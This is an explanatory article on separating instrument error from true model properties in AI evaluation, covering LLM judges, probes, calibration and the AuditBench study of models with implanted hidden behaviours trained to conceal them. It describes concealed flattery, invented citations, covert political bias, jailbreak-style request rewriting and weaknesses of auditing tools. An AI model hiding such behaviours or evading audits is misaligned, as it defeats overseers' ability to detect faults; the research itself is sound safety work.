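# Separating a Measuring Instrument's Errors from a Model's True Properties in AI Evaluation

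## What an evaluation score contains besides the model

An AI evaluation tests some property of an AI system, such as how often it answers correctly, how readily it helps with dangerous requests, or whether it deceives its users. Developers, auditors and regulators use the results to compare systems and to decide whether one is fit for release. The result is usually a single number. It depends on both the *tested model*, the system whose property people want to know, and the *instrument* used to measure that property, which may be another AI model, a statistical method or just a particular wording of the questions. Every instrument introduces its own errors, but people tend to read the number as a fact about the tested model alone.

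Older sciences have a discipline for separating an instrument's errors from the properties it measures, called metrology, but AI has only begun to develop one. Perrier (2025) points out in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that capability and risk cannot be measured directly. Evaluators infer them from indirect signs, much as psychologists infer intelligence from answers to test questions. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, found that current measurements of AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision.

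### Four instruments

Evaluators commonly use a second language model, called a *judge*, to grade free-form answers. For example, if a medical chatbot answers 1,000 patients' questions, the judge compares each answer with a doctor's reference answer and marks it correct or incorrect, and the evaluator publishes the share marked correct. Other judges compare two models' answers to the same question and pick the better one, which produces a win rate.

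A *linear probe* uses the tested model's activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes while processing text. To score a new text, the probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the products. It then compares the score with a threshold to give a verdict such as "deceptive" or "honest". Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples, such as activations recorded while the model wrote honest statements and while it wrote lies.

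A *red-team pipeline* attacks the model using a list of harmful goals, such as getting help with a phishing website. It rewrites each request to get past the model's safety training, for example by adding an instruction to begin the reply with words of agreement. A judge then decides whether the reply achieved the goal. The output is the *attack success rate*, the share of goals the judge counts as achieved.

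The *prompt template* is easy to overlook because it gives no verdict. It is the fixed text around each test question, which consists of the instructions, the order of the answer options, and any solved examples. It produces the prompt that the tested model receives, so it affects the answer before a judge or an answer parser (the program that picks out the chosen option) processes it. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) crossed four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the options to make 16 versions of one multiple-choice test. Most evaluations use several of these instruments, and their errors combine.

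### The target, and two ways of missing it

The *target quantity*, which statisticians call the estimand, is the true value that an evaluation is meant to estimate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show why it needs to be stated. They imagine a team that tries two attack methods on one system and gets success rates of 0.65 and 0.40. The difference accurately describes those runs, but the claim that the first method is *better* concerns how often each would succeed over the whole population of attacks of interest, which nobody has observed. Clinical trials likewise use results from their patients to draw conclusions about future patients, and comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would not be a valid way to judge which is better.

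An instrument can miss its target in two ways. *Bias* is the difference between the target and the average reading over many repetitions of the evaluation. *Random error* is the scatter of single readings around that average. So

reading = target + bias + random error.

Averaging ten weighings reduces the random error of a bathroom scale whose needle trembles, but it doesn't correct the bias of a scale that always adds two kilograms.

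### What a binary instrument reads

Many instruments give a yes-or-no result, and we can calculate their bias exactly. Two numbers describe such an instrument. Its *sensitivity*, q1, is the share of actual positives that it marks positive. For a judge grading answers, this is the share of correct answers that it marks correct. Its *specificity*, q0, is the share of actual negatives that it marks negative, so the false-positive rate is 1 − q0.

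Let θ be the true share of correct answers. An answer can earn the mark "correct" by two routes. It may be correct, with probability θ, and the judge recognises it, with probability q1. Or it may be wrong, with probability 1 − θ, and the judge lets it through, with probability 1 − q0. The expected reading p is the sum over both routes:

p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the equation for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and Chouldechova and colleagues derive the same one for attack success rates. The equation is much older than either derivation, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship.

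Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers (q1 = 0.90) and rejects 80% of wrong ones (q0 = 0.80), and the model it grades is right exactly half the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge passes 450 of the 500 correct ones and 100 of the 500 wrong ones. The model's measured accuracy is therefore 0.55, while its true accuracy is 0.50.

Even if the judge's mistakes fall at random on individual answers, the total is biased, because wrongly passed answers outnumber wrongly failed ones by 100 to 50. The bias is (1 − q0)(1 − θ) − (1 − q1)θ, which for this judge is zero at θ = 2/3 and negative above it, so a model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.83. Lee and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which an imperfect judge overestimates weak models and underestimates strong ones. The distortion is worst for rare behaviours. If "positive" means "harmful" and the model does harm in 5% of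 its answers, an instrument with the same error rates gives a figure of 23.5%, and about four in five of the answers it flags are harmless.

Collecting the terms in θ gives a more useful form of the equation:

p = (1 − q0) + (q1 + q0 − 1)·θ.

This is a straight line that starts at the false-positive rate, which is the instrument's reading for a model with no true positives, and rises with slope q1 + q0 − 1. The slope is called *Youden's J*, after Youden, who wanted an objective way to rank imperfect medical tests (*Index for rating diagnostic tests*, 1950). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) traces the index back further, to Peirce in 1884. A perfect instrument has J = 1. The judge above has J = 0.70, so a true improvement of ten points, from 0.50 to 0.60, shows up as seven, from 0.55 to 0.62. When J = 0, the line is flat. For example, a judge that marks every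 answer correct has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so it gives every model a score of 1.

Neither J nor plain accuracy is enough to determine the bias, which depends on q1 and q0 separately. Swapping the two error rates, so that q1 = 0.80 and q0 = 0.90, leaves J at 0.70 and the judge's accuracy at 85% when half the answers are correct, but it lowers the same model's measured score from 0.55 to 0.45.

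### Why a bigger test does not help

People usually respond to a doubtful score by running more test items, which reduces the random error. For n independent items, the standard error of the reading (its typical distance from its own average, p) is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table uses the judge from the worked example, whose average reading is 0.55 when the true rate is 0.50.

| Test items | Standard error | Range of 95% of readings | Does the range include the true 0.50? |
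|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.45 to 0.65 | yes |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.52 to 0.58 | no |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.54 to 0.56 | no |

The evaluation with 100 items is imprecise but not misleading. The one with 10,000 gives a narrow interval around the wrong value, so anyone who trusts that interval is worse off than with 100 items. In the method of Lee and colleagues, an unlimited supply of test items removes the uncertainty due to the test set but not the uncertainty about q1 and q0, which only more items with trusted labels can reduce.

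Prompt templates have a similar problem. Li and Ni observe that if one wording makes every question a little easier, averaging over more questions does not remove the shift. The shift is a bias if every repetition of the evaluation would use that wording, but it is random error if each repetition could use any of many interchangeable wordings, in which case averaging over more wordings reduces it.

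### From a vague concept to a number

Unlike "correct" as used so far, "safe" has no settled meaning, so someone has to define it before there is a θ to estimate. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a four-level scheme for this from political science. The levels are the background concept, with all the meanings people attach to it; the systematized concept, an explicit definition that connects it to observable things; the instruments; and the measurements they produce.

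Their example is text that demeans social groups. One might define the quantity of interest by choosing particular groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities) and particular patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and taking the number of such patterns in an output. One builds the instrument only after settling this definition, by choosing annotators, writing their guidelines and deciding how to add up the counts. If the list of patterns leaves out common slurs, the definition is at fault and needs revising. If the annotators overlook patterns that are on the list, the definition may be fine, and the fault is measurement error, which calls for changes to the instrument, such as clearer guidelines.

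Chouldechova and colleagues apply the scheme to red teaming, with safety as the concept. The definition specifies which replies count as undesirable, which population of harmful requests matters and what resources the attacker has. Together these fix a true attack success probability. The operational test replaces the population with a finite list of prompts and the ideal criterion with an actual judge. Measurement error is the gap between the measured attack success rate and the true probability. They call the distance between the definition and safety itself a conceptual gap. If an unsafe reply were defined as any reply containing the word "hibiscus", a simple text search would have q1 = q0 = 1, and its readings would be free of judge error but worthless. Labelled data would not reveal the mistake, because the labels would follow the same definition. In a real example, most jailbreaking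 studies equate safety with refusal to comply with harmful prompts, which other researchers increasingly question.

The equation for p covers only the lower half of this chain. It takes the definition as given and deals with the instrument's departures from it. It also relies on an assumption, since Lee and colleagues take human judgement as the truth and suppose that human disagreement is absent or settled by a rule agreed beforehand. Wallach and colleagues stress that no universally accepted labels exist for abstract concepts. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore always relative to somebody's labels, though I would not call the two positions contradictory.

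### Where the tools come from

AI evaluation borrows most of its statistics for measurement error from psychology and epidemiology. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that random error in two measurements makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is, and he gave a formula to correct for this. Traub describes the dispute that followed in *Classical Test Theory in historical Perspective*. Spearman applied the formula to Karl Pearson's finding that mental traits of brothers correlate at about 0.5, and got 0.8. Pearson was furious, and replied that the formula must be wrong because it could produce correlations above one, which are impossible. Spearman blamed sampling error and advised setting such values to one. He also conceded that his formula corrected only what he called "accidental" errors and not "regular" ones, a limit that matters here. Pearson's objection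 still applies. When Li and Ni used the formula on two measures of how hard images are for a neural network to learn, it returned impossible correlations in 70 of 100 image classes.

Spearman's formula combines all accidental error into one term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, divides the variation in scores by source, so an investigator can distinguish a shift shared by every test item from noise in individual items. The theory is well suited to studying prompt templates, and it can be used to estimate a score's reliability, the share of its variance that would reappear under new wordings.

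The correction for yes-or-no instruments comes from disease screening. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people are ill, and gave the adjustment, which rearranges the equation for p to find θ. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study, of whom 12, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. With an estimated sensitivity of 0.941 and specificity of 0.969, the corrected figure is 2.4%, so more than half of the positives were probably false. However, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mainly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

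Rogan and Gladen call a procedure a test only if it does better than chance, meaning J is above zero. Edwards and colleagues also accept procedures that do worse than chance, because these still carry information if their error rates are known. The method fails outright only when J = 0.

The adjustment took nearly half a century to reach language-model judges. Fiedler finds that evaluators still commonly publish raw judge scores as if they were direct measurements, without a correction or a confidence interval.

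### The steps of the work

For any of the four instruments, getting from a raw score to a defensible estimate takes five steps.

1. State the target quantity: which property, over which population of inputs, by whose labels.
2. Find reference systems, meaning models or outputs whose true property someone has established, either by building it in or by careful labelling.
3. Run the instrument on these references and measure its response. For a binary instrument this means estimating q1 and q0.
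4. Use the measured response to correct the raw score, and carry the uncertainty of the error rates into the result.
5. Check that the correction carries over to the model under test. Error rates measured on one model's outputs need not hold for another's, and Fiedler reports a comparison of two models in which sharing them turned a true advantage into a confident finding of the opposite.

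## Reference systems whose true properties are known

To estimate an instrument's error rates, an evaluator has to test it on something whose true property is already known. A laboratory, for example, checks its scale with a 100-gram weight. There are no ready-made standards for honesty or harmlessness, so evaluators make their own, and each way of making them reveals some of the instrument's errors but not others.

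The easiest reference to create is a *null*, a comparison whose true difference is zero. An evaluator asks one model the same questions twice, treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different models, and compares the scores. Any difference is random error. By repeating this many times, the evaluator can learn how large a gap between two different models must be before it is unlikely to be random error. For judges that compare pairs of answers, the null is a pair of identical answers.

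Passing a null test, which compares things with no true difference, proves little alone. Even a judge that marks every answer correct will pass. A null test therefore needs a *positive control*, a comparison with a difference built in deliberately. An instrument that passes both tests responds to the property, or at least to something correlated with it, but its absolute readings may still be far off. For example, a judge with a 20% false-positive rate can pass both because its false positives inflate both scores in each comparison.

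To check absolute readings, an evaluator needs outputs with trusted labels, from which to estimate q1 and q0 directly. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used a language model to label medical answers as harmful or safe. Kaplan tested this classifier on a dataset that pairs each question with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. On 200 questions, it labelled every correct answer safe and 77% of the harmful answers harmful. This puts q1 at 0.77 and q0 near 1, although zero false positives in 200 answers is still compatible with a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. The dataset's labels are based on how each answer was produced rather than on a doctor's review, so some of the 23% that the classifier labelled safe may actually be harmless.

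Labels from reviewers can be less independent than they seem. Kaplan checked another classifier, which decides whether a reply is aligned, against labels for 60 replies. An AI assistant labelled all 60, and Kaplan labelled 20 of them. The classifier agreed with these labels 96% of the time on replies that took a clear position, but for most of the sample this was agreement between two language models. People also disagree about the right label for some properties, such as deception.

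### The calibration curve

Labelled outputs also let an evaluator trace the *instrument response*, the way the reading changes with the true value. The method is to take a pool of known positives and a pool of known negatives, mix them in chosen proportions, and run the instrument on each mixture. For the judge in the earlier example, with q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.80, the expected results per 1,000 outputs are:

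| True rate | True positives marked positive | Negatives marked positive | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 45 | 190 | 0.235 |
| 20% | 180 | 160 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 0.55 |

An evaluator can calculate both error rates from these points. The first row gives the false-positive rate, 0.20. The slope is J = (0.55 − 0.20)/0.50 = 0.70, and adding the two gives q1 = 0.90. The first row matters most for rare behaviours. An increase in harmful outputs from 0% to 5% raises the reading by only 3.5 points, so an evaluator who has never run a batch of pure negatives could mistake a harmless model's 20% reading for a serious problem.

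Pure batches are better than mixtures for someone who wants only q1 and q0. With 1,000 outputs in each batch, the standard error of J is about 0.034 when it is estimated from a line through the 0% and 50% mixtures, and 0.016 when it is estimated from one batch of pure negatives and one of pure positives. Moreover, if the instrument grades each output separately, the equation for p guarantees a straight line however bad the judge is.

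Intermediate mixtures are worth testing when an answer's grade can depend on the rest of the batch, for example when a judge grades the answers against each other or a pipeline sets its threshold from the batch. If the curve bends, q1 and q0 change with the true rate, and no single pair of values will correct the score. Even if the curve is straight, it holds only for positives like those in the pool. A model that rarely misbehaves may do so in subtler ways that the judge misses more often.

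### Drift at known doses

Kaplan's main instrument measures *disposition drift*, a change in a model's tendencies after further training. It has 30 questions on whether a model declines resources or influence that its task doesn't need, and 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified, each in six wordings. Another 35 questions are plainly harmful requests. A language model classifies each reply as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the share of aligned replies.

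For the null test, each of 40 model versions answered every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Readings of one unaltered model also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which is a reason to run both sides of a comparison on the same instance.

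To create the positive controls, Kaplan further trained (fine-tuned) two models on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of harmful answers, or *dose*, from 0 to 100%. The baseline was the 0% version rather than the original model, to exclude the effects of fine-tuning itself. Those effects can be large. Training on correct advice alone cut one model's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points. The other model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave the aligned answer to 84.5% of the self-interest questions at a dose of 100%, compared with 96.6% at 0%.

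Kaplan also reports a *minimum detectable drift*. If a model had truly changed by this amount, four out of five runs of the test would find a significant difference. It equals 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, it is about 3 points for Qwen when the model reasons before answering, and between 6.5 and 11 points in noisier settings. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions. A better classifier would hardly help, since the classifier contributed only 2 to 16% of the variability and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness.

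When no drift appears, the useful figure is how much could have gone undetected. Kaplan gives an *equivalence bound*, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. At a dose of 75%, with reasoning on, Qwen's drift in self-interest was within 3 points of zero. Kaplan calculated these bounds after the experiments. The earlier method that the instrument adapts set them in advance, which is stronger because nobody can then choose a threshold to suit the result.

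The bound was sound, but it held only for the model with its reasoning on. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same weights showed drifts of about 5, 15, 30 and 43 points at doses of 25, 50, 75 and 100%. With reasoning on, the drift was undetectable at doses up to 75% and about 9 points at 90%.

A dose series is therefore not quite a calibration curve. Kaplan's series plots results against the share of harmful training data, whereas a mixture of labelled outputs can be plotted against the true rate. Nobody knows independently how strong a disposition a 75% dose produces, so the flat stretch alone could mean either that the instrument had failed or that the answers had not changed. The medical questions favour the second explanation. At the 75% dose, the classifier flagged 2% of the model's medical answers as harmful with reasoning on and 42% with it off, so the answers given with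 reasoning on contained far less harm to detect.

When the same judge grades a model before and after a change, only some of the judge's bias cancels, contrary to Kaplan's argument that the biases cancel. The false-positive rate drops out of the difference between the two scores, but the judge still shrinks the true drift by the factor J, even if q1 and q0 are the same for both versions.

### AuditBench

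To test tools for discovering unknown behaviours, researchers implant a behaviour in a model, which they often call a *model organism*. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 of these, made from Llama 3.3 70B, a publicly available language model. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

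They implanted each behaviour in two ways. In *transcript distillation*, the model trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, it trained on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour as something researchers had observed in the model. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, which would make an audit trivial, so each was then trained not to confess, by one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model on evasive replies. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions as negative examples, and produced models that confessed less. Combining the 14 behaviours, two implanting methods and two kinds of concealment training gave 56 models.

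The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chats with the tested model, usually with one extra tool to help, and then submits up to ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Another language model counts the audit as a success if any guess matches the actual behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model in each of 13 tool configurations, nearly 12,000 in all.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
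|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, used by hand | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

*Text completion* has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, *user sampling* has it write the user's next message, and *prefilling* forces the first words of its reply. "Scaffolded" means a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts for the technique. This makes a large difference, partly because in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, auditors without this help never used it. *Honesty steering* adds a direction associated with honest answers to the model's activations. It made the audits worse because steered models often admitted to faults they did not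 have, and the auditor then followed false leads.

Honesty steering is one of five *white-box* tools, which read or alter the tested model's activations. Whether such tools help depends on how the researchers made the model:

| Implanted by | Trained against confession by | Average change from adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
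| Transcripts | SFT | +0.9 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

White-box tools would have appeared to help auditors in a benchmark made only of models like those in the first row, and to hurt them in one made only of models like those in the last row. The strongest tool's results also depend on how the models were trained. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with SFT, but no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points on transcript-trained models with KTO. Average success across all configurations was 51.3% for the first group and 22.2% for the second.

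So an auditing tool's sensitivity depends on how the reference was made, and Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which method comes closest to a future model with a real fault. The smaller differences also need caution because they are averages over only 14 behaviours, and results for some behaviours vary widely between tools. Plain chat exposed one document-trained model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits, while scaffolded prefilling exposed it in 15. The researchers also tuned their tools on 12 models that all had SFT, and the published rates include behaviours from that group, which may have slightly widened the gap between SFT and KTO.

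### The missing false-alarm rate

All of these figures measure sensitivity. Sheshadri and colleagues audited no unaltered model, so nobody knows how often the same auditor would report a hidden behaviour where there is none. The auditor was told that somebody had planted a behaviour, urged to keep looking, and allowed ten guesses. Given the same instructions and an unaltered model, it would presumably still submit a list. Without a specificity, it is impossible to calculate J or the probability that a model has a hidden behaviour when the auditor reports one.

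In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) implanted three harmless quirks in small models, among them a fixation on submarines and a set of false beliefs about baking cakes. To estimate how often their tools would seem to succeed by luck, they scored the output for models with one quirk against a different quirk. The AuditBench guesses would allow the same check without new audits, since a grader could compare the ten guesses about each model with the 13 behaviours it does not have. That would give the rate of lucky matches for a list of ten, but not the rate at which an auditor reports a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

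To measure the false-positive rate, evaluators need unaltered models and an auditor that is free to report nothing. But an unaltered model can have faults too. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the original Llama has quirks of its own, so an auditor could report a real fault that nobody implanted, and the grader would mark the report wrong.

### Are implanted behaviours easier to find than natural ones?

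Training a model on thousands of texts about a single quirk, which developers of ordinary models don't do, may leave marks of its own, and a tool could score well by detecting those marks. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested 33 models with implanted behaviours. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the implanted behaviour, subtracted one set of activations from the other at the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), and averaged the results. When they translated the average difference into words, a model trained on false facts about cakes still yielded "Culinary". When they added the difference back into the model at greater strength, it wrote text resembling its training data.

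An agent with these results and five exchanges with the model identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat, even with 50 exchanges. The broad fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. When every training text shares one theme, a model can improve its predictions by representing that theme all the time. In support of this explanation, cancelling the difference made all three models they examined worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts and two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

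This is good evidence that some tests on implanted behaviours overstate how well a tool would work elsewhere. The evidence is strongest for tools that compare a model with an earlier version, which an outside auditor often doesn't have.

The obvious fix is to mix unrelated text into the training data, but findings on this conflict. Minder and colleagues found that adding even one unrelated text for every ten relevant ones weakened the traces considerably, although in one model it also weakened the implanted belief. Szablewski and colleagues mixed the two in equal parts and kept the strength of the behaviour roughly constant. They ran eight comparisons using *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Mixing lowered accuracy in two comparisons, raised it in two and made no real difference in four. The studies implanted different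 behaviours and scored success differently, so neither refutes the other, but a developer can't assume that a model trained on mixed data is a harder test.

Other changes more consistently made the behaviours harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues worked the quirk into a stage of one model's original training instead of adding it afterwards, and this version was usually among the hardest to read. They also trained fresh models to imitate the outputs of models that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of cases in these imitators, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models. Both kinds of model showed the quirk about equally often, so the tools' success depended on more than how strongly a model misbehaves.

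Implanting a behaviour can also damage the model in ways that hide the behaviour. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined published models that use a secret rule to decide whether to buy a car. Their makers had trained them to answer only yes or no, and one model gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. An auditor who fails to uncover the rule in such a model learns little about how the same questions would work on an undamaged one. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from Arcadia Alignment, likewise calls for more natural model organisms.

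Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the car-buying models by a gentler method. The *logit lens*, a white-box tool that translates activations into likely next words, improved most at exposing the rule in the models whose general ability recovered most. In their own medical models, retaining more ability was associated with easier detection of some implanted biases and harder detection of others. They therefore recommend checking general knowledge, chat quality and naturalness of reasoning as well as the behaviour itself. They also moved one model's weights a fifth of the way back towards the original, which removed some of the damage without changing the rate of biased answers.

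These tests can therefore be biased in either direction. No study measures the size of the bias, because that would require natural hidden behaviours that are already known. I would read a success rate on implanted behaviours as a result about the recipe used to implant them. Testing several recipes that produce the behaviour at matched rates at least shows how much the success rate depends on the recipe.

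### Who confirms the implant?

A reference system is only as reliable as the evidence that it has the property. In AuditBench, a language model confirmed each implanted behaviour by grading replies in 50 scenarios written to elicit it. The scenarios came from an adapted version of the pipeline that produced the training conversations. Claude models wrote those conversations, ran the audits and graded the guesses. If these models share a blind spot, the reference and the test can agree and both be wrong.

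The training data are evidence in their own right, so the check is not entirely circular. The original Llama was also graded the same way, and every altered model showed its intended behaviour more often than the original did. If the grader has the same error rates on both, its false positives cancel in the comparison, so the difference shows that the training changed something in the intended direction. It does not show how strong the behaviour is, because the slope J remains unknown. The matched behaviour rates in Szablewski and colleagues' study also come from a language-model judge. If that judge detects a quirk more easily in one style of writing, models with equal measured rates may differ in how often they actually show the quirk.

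Confirming that a model has the intended behaviour also doesn't rule out unintended ones. After their first round of audits, Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that many KTO models sometimes wrote the user's next message after their own. The worst model did this in 66.3% of test replies. About 11% of the KTO training examples had a user's message where the model's reply should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments.

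Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by choosing behaviours that a simple program can verify. Wang and colleagues trained medical models to pick a particular multiple-choice answer when the patient belonged to a certain group, for example a low dose for Asian patients. A program can count those answers without judging tone or intent. They also counted how often the models picked the same answer on matched cases without this trigger, which separates a conditional bias from a general tendency to pick that answer.

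Compiled networks provide more certainty because nobody has to infer what they compute. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, translates a short program, such as one that sorts a sequence, directly into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Researchers know every intermediate quantity the network computes and where it is stored, so they can check whether a probe or another white-box tool recovers it. However, these networks don't converse or deceive, and their tidy weights look little like those produced by training. Researchers can therefore use them to expose a faulty white-box tool, but not to measure a judge's error rates.

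## Measuring the errors of a language-model judge

Before measuring a judge's errors, an evaluator has to define the judge. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge as a configuration of six parts: the exact version of the model, the chat template (the formatting that marks where each message starts and ends), the rubric (the grading instructions), the decoding settings that control how the model picks each word, the parser that extracts the verdict, and the software that runs the model. Changing any of these makes a new judge, so the evaluator has to measure the errors again.

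The parser that reads a judge's verdicts can also change the results. When Usami and colleagues asked the model Devstral Small 2 for verdicts in a fixed format, it wrapped 211 of 612 in extra formatting marks, and the parser rejected them. One wording of the rubric produced 188 of these rejections, and another produced only 23. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of judges debated before deciding, and the software counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. Debate appeared to raise one pair's accuracy by 32 points, but nobody had logged the unreadable verdicts, so part of the gain may come from that rule.

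A newer or larger model is not a safe substitute either. Yang and colleagues tested three upgrades between consecutive releases of the MiniMax models, each on three sets of paired answers, and found no significant improvement in any of the nine comparisons. A judge that does well on one test set may not do well on another. In *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on one benchmark and 20th on another. Providers also sometimes update hosted models without notice, which is one reason *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) asks evaluators to record the access date along with the version, settings, prompt and scoring method.

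### Verdicts against trusted labels

The basic test compares verdicts with trusted labels and counts the four combinations, which gives q1 and q0. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) assembled 210 short science answers from known parts, so that it was certain which points on a ten-point checklist each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged every point, accepting 10.4% of the absent points and rejecting 0.1% of the present ones, so q1 = 0.999, q0 = 0.896 and J = 0.895. The overall error rate of 4.7% does not show that nearly all the errors were acceptances of absent points.

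The errors also clustered, with five of the 130 checklist lines accounting for 25 of the 85 errors. Zhu therefore calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, which gave an interval of 5.5 to 15.5% for the false-positive rate. Treating the roughly 800 absent points as independent would give a narrower interval of about 8 to 13%. The parser failed on another 30 answers, all from three questions, and two of those questions dropped out of the results.

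Many evaluators report a single agreement figure instead of two error rates. Norman and colleagues recommend Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa also depends on the mix of test items. For the judge in the earlier worked example, with q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.80, kappa is 0.70 when half the answers are correct and 0.25 when 5% are. An evaluator who wants to correct a score later therefore needs the two error rates rather than kappa.

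Norman and colleagues found kappa 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge on MT-Bench, a set of expert-labelled comparisons. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, although they attribute it to chance. With three equally common labels (A, B and tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report about 0.5. A likely reason for the rest of the gap is that their agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa includes them.

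### Identical answers

Researchers can detect some of a judge's errors without labels. If a judge compares two copies of the same answer, the only correct verdict is a tie. Usami and colleagues call any other verdict *dark current*, by analogy with the signal a light sensor produces in darkness.

Two judges, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B, compared duplicate answers to 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public dataset of answers labeled "chosen" or "rejected". Each judge used two rubrics. The neutral rubric asks for the better answer and allows a tie if the two are substantially equivalent. The strict rubric allows a winner only if one answer has a material advantage. Each of the four combinations of judge and rubric produced 0 false preferences in 102 pairs, but with so few pairs, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is still 2.9%.

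In a later run on the same questions, gpt-oss-120b showed 2 false preferences under the neutral rubric, a rate of 2%. The upper limit on that rate was 6.0%, so the judge did not meet the standard set in advance, an upper limit of 5%.

The duplicates need to resemble the text the judge will grade. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of ordinary duplicates but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of blank ones. Pooling the two sets would give a false-preference rate of 67%, although the judge made no such error on real text.

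### The same pair in both orders

Showing a judge the same two answers in both orders separates its preference for an answer from its preference for a position. Usami and colleagues did this with 60 pairs of answers that were worded differently but met the same requirements, so the right verdict was always a tie.

| Judge | Same answer wins twice | Same position wins twice | Winner in one order only | Tie twice | False preferences |
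|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 26% |

The top two judges have almost the same rate of false preferences. Averaging over both orders would cancel nearly all of Llama's, which come from position, but would leave nearly half of Qwen2.5-14B's, which follow the content.

The size of position bias varies widely between judges. Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders and measured how far its choices of the first position departed from an even split. The departure ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Verdicts were less stable on harder questions. When the order was reversed, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs in MT-Bench and 17% in JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers.

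The direction of position bias can vary even for one model. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position in 273 of 329 comparisons whose outcome depended on the order, whereas in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A published figure for a model's position bias is therefore a poor substitute for testing the configuration in use.

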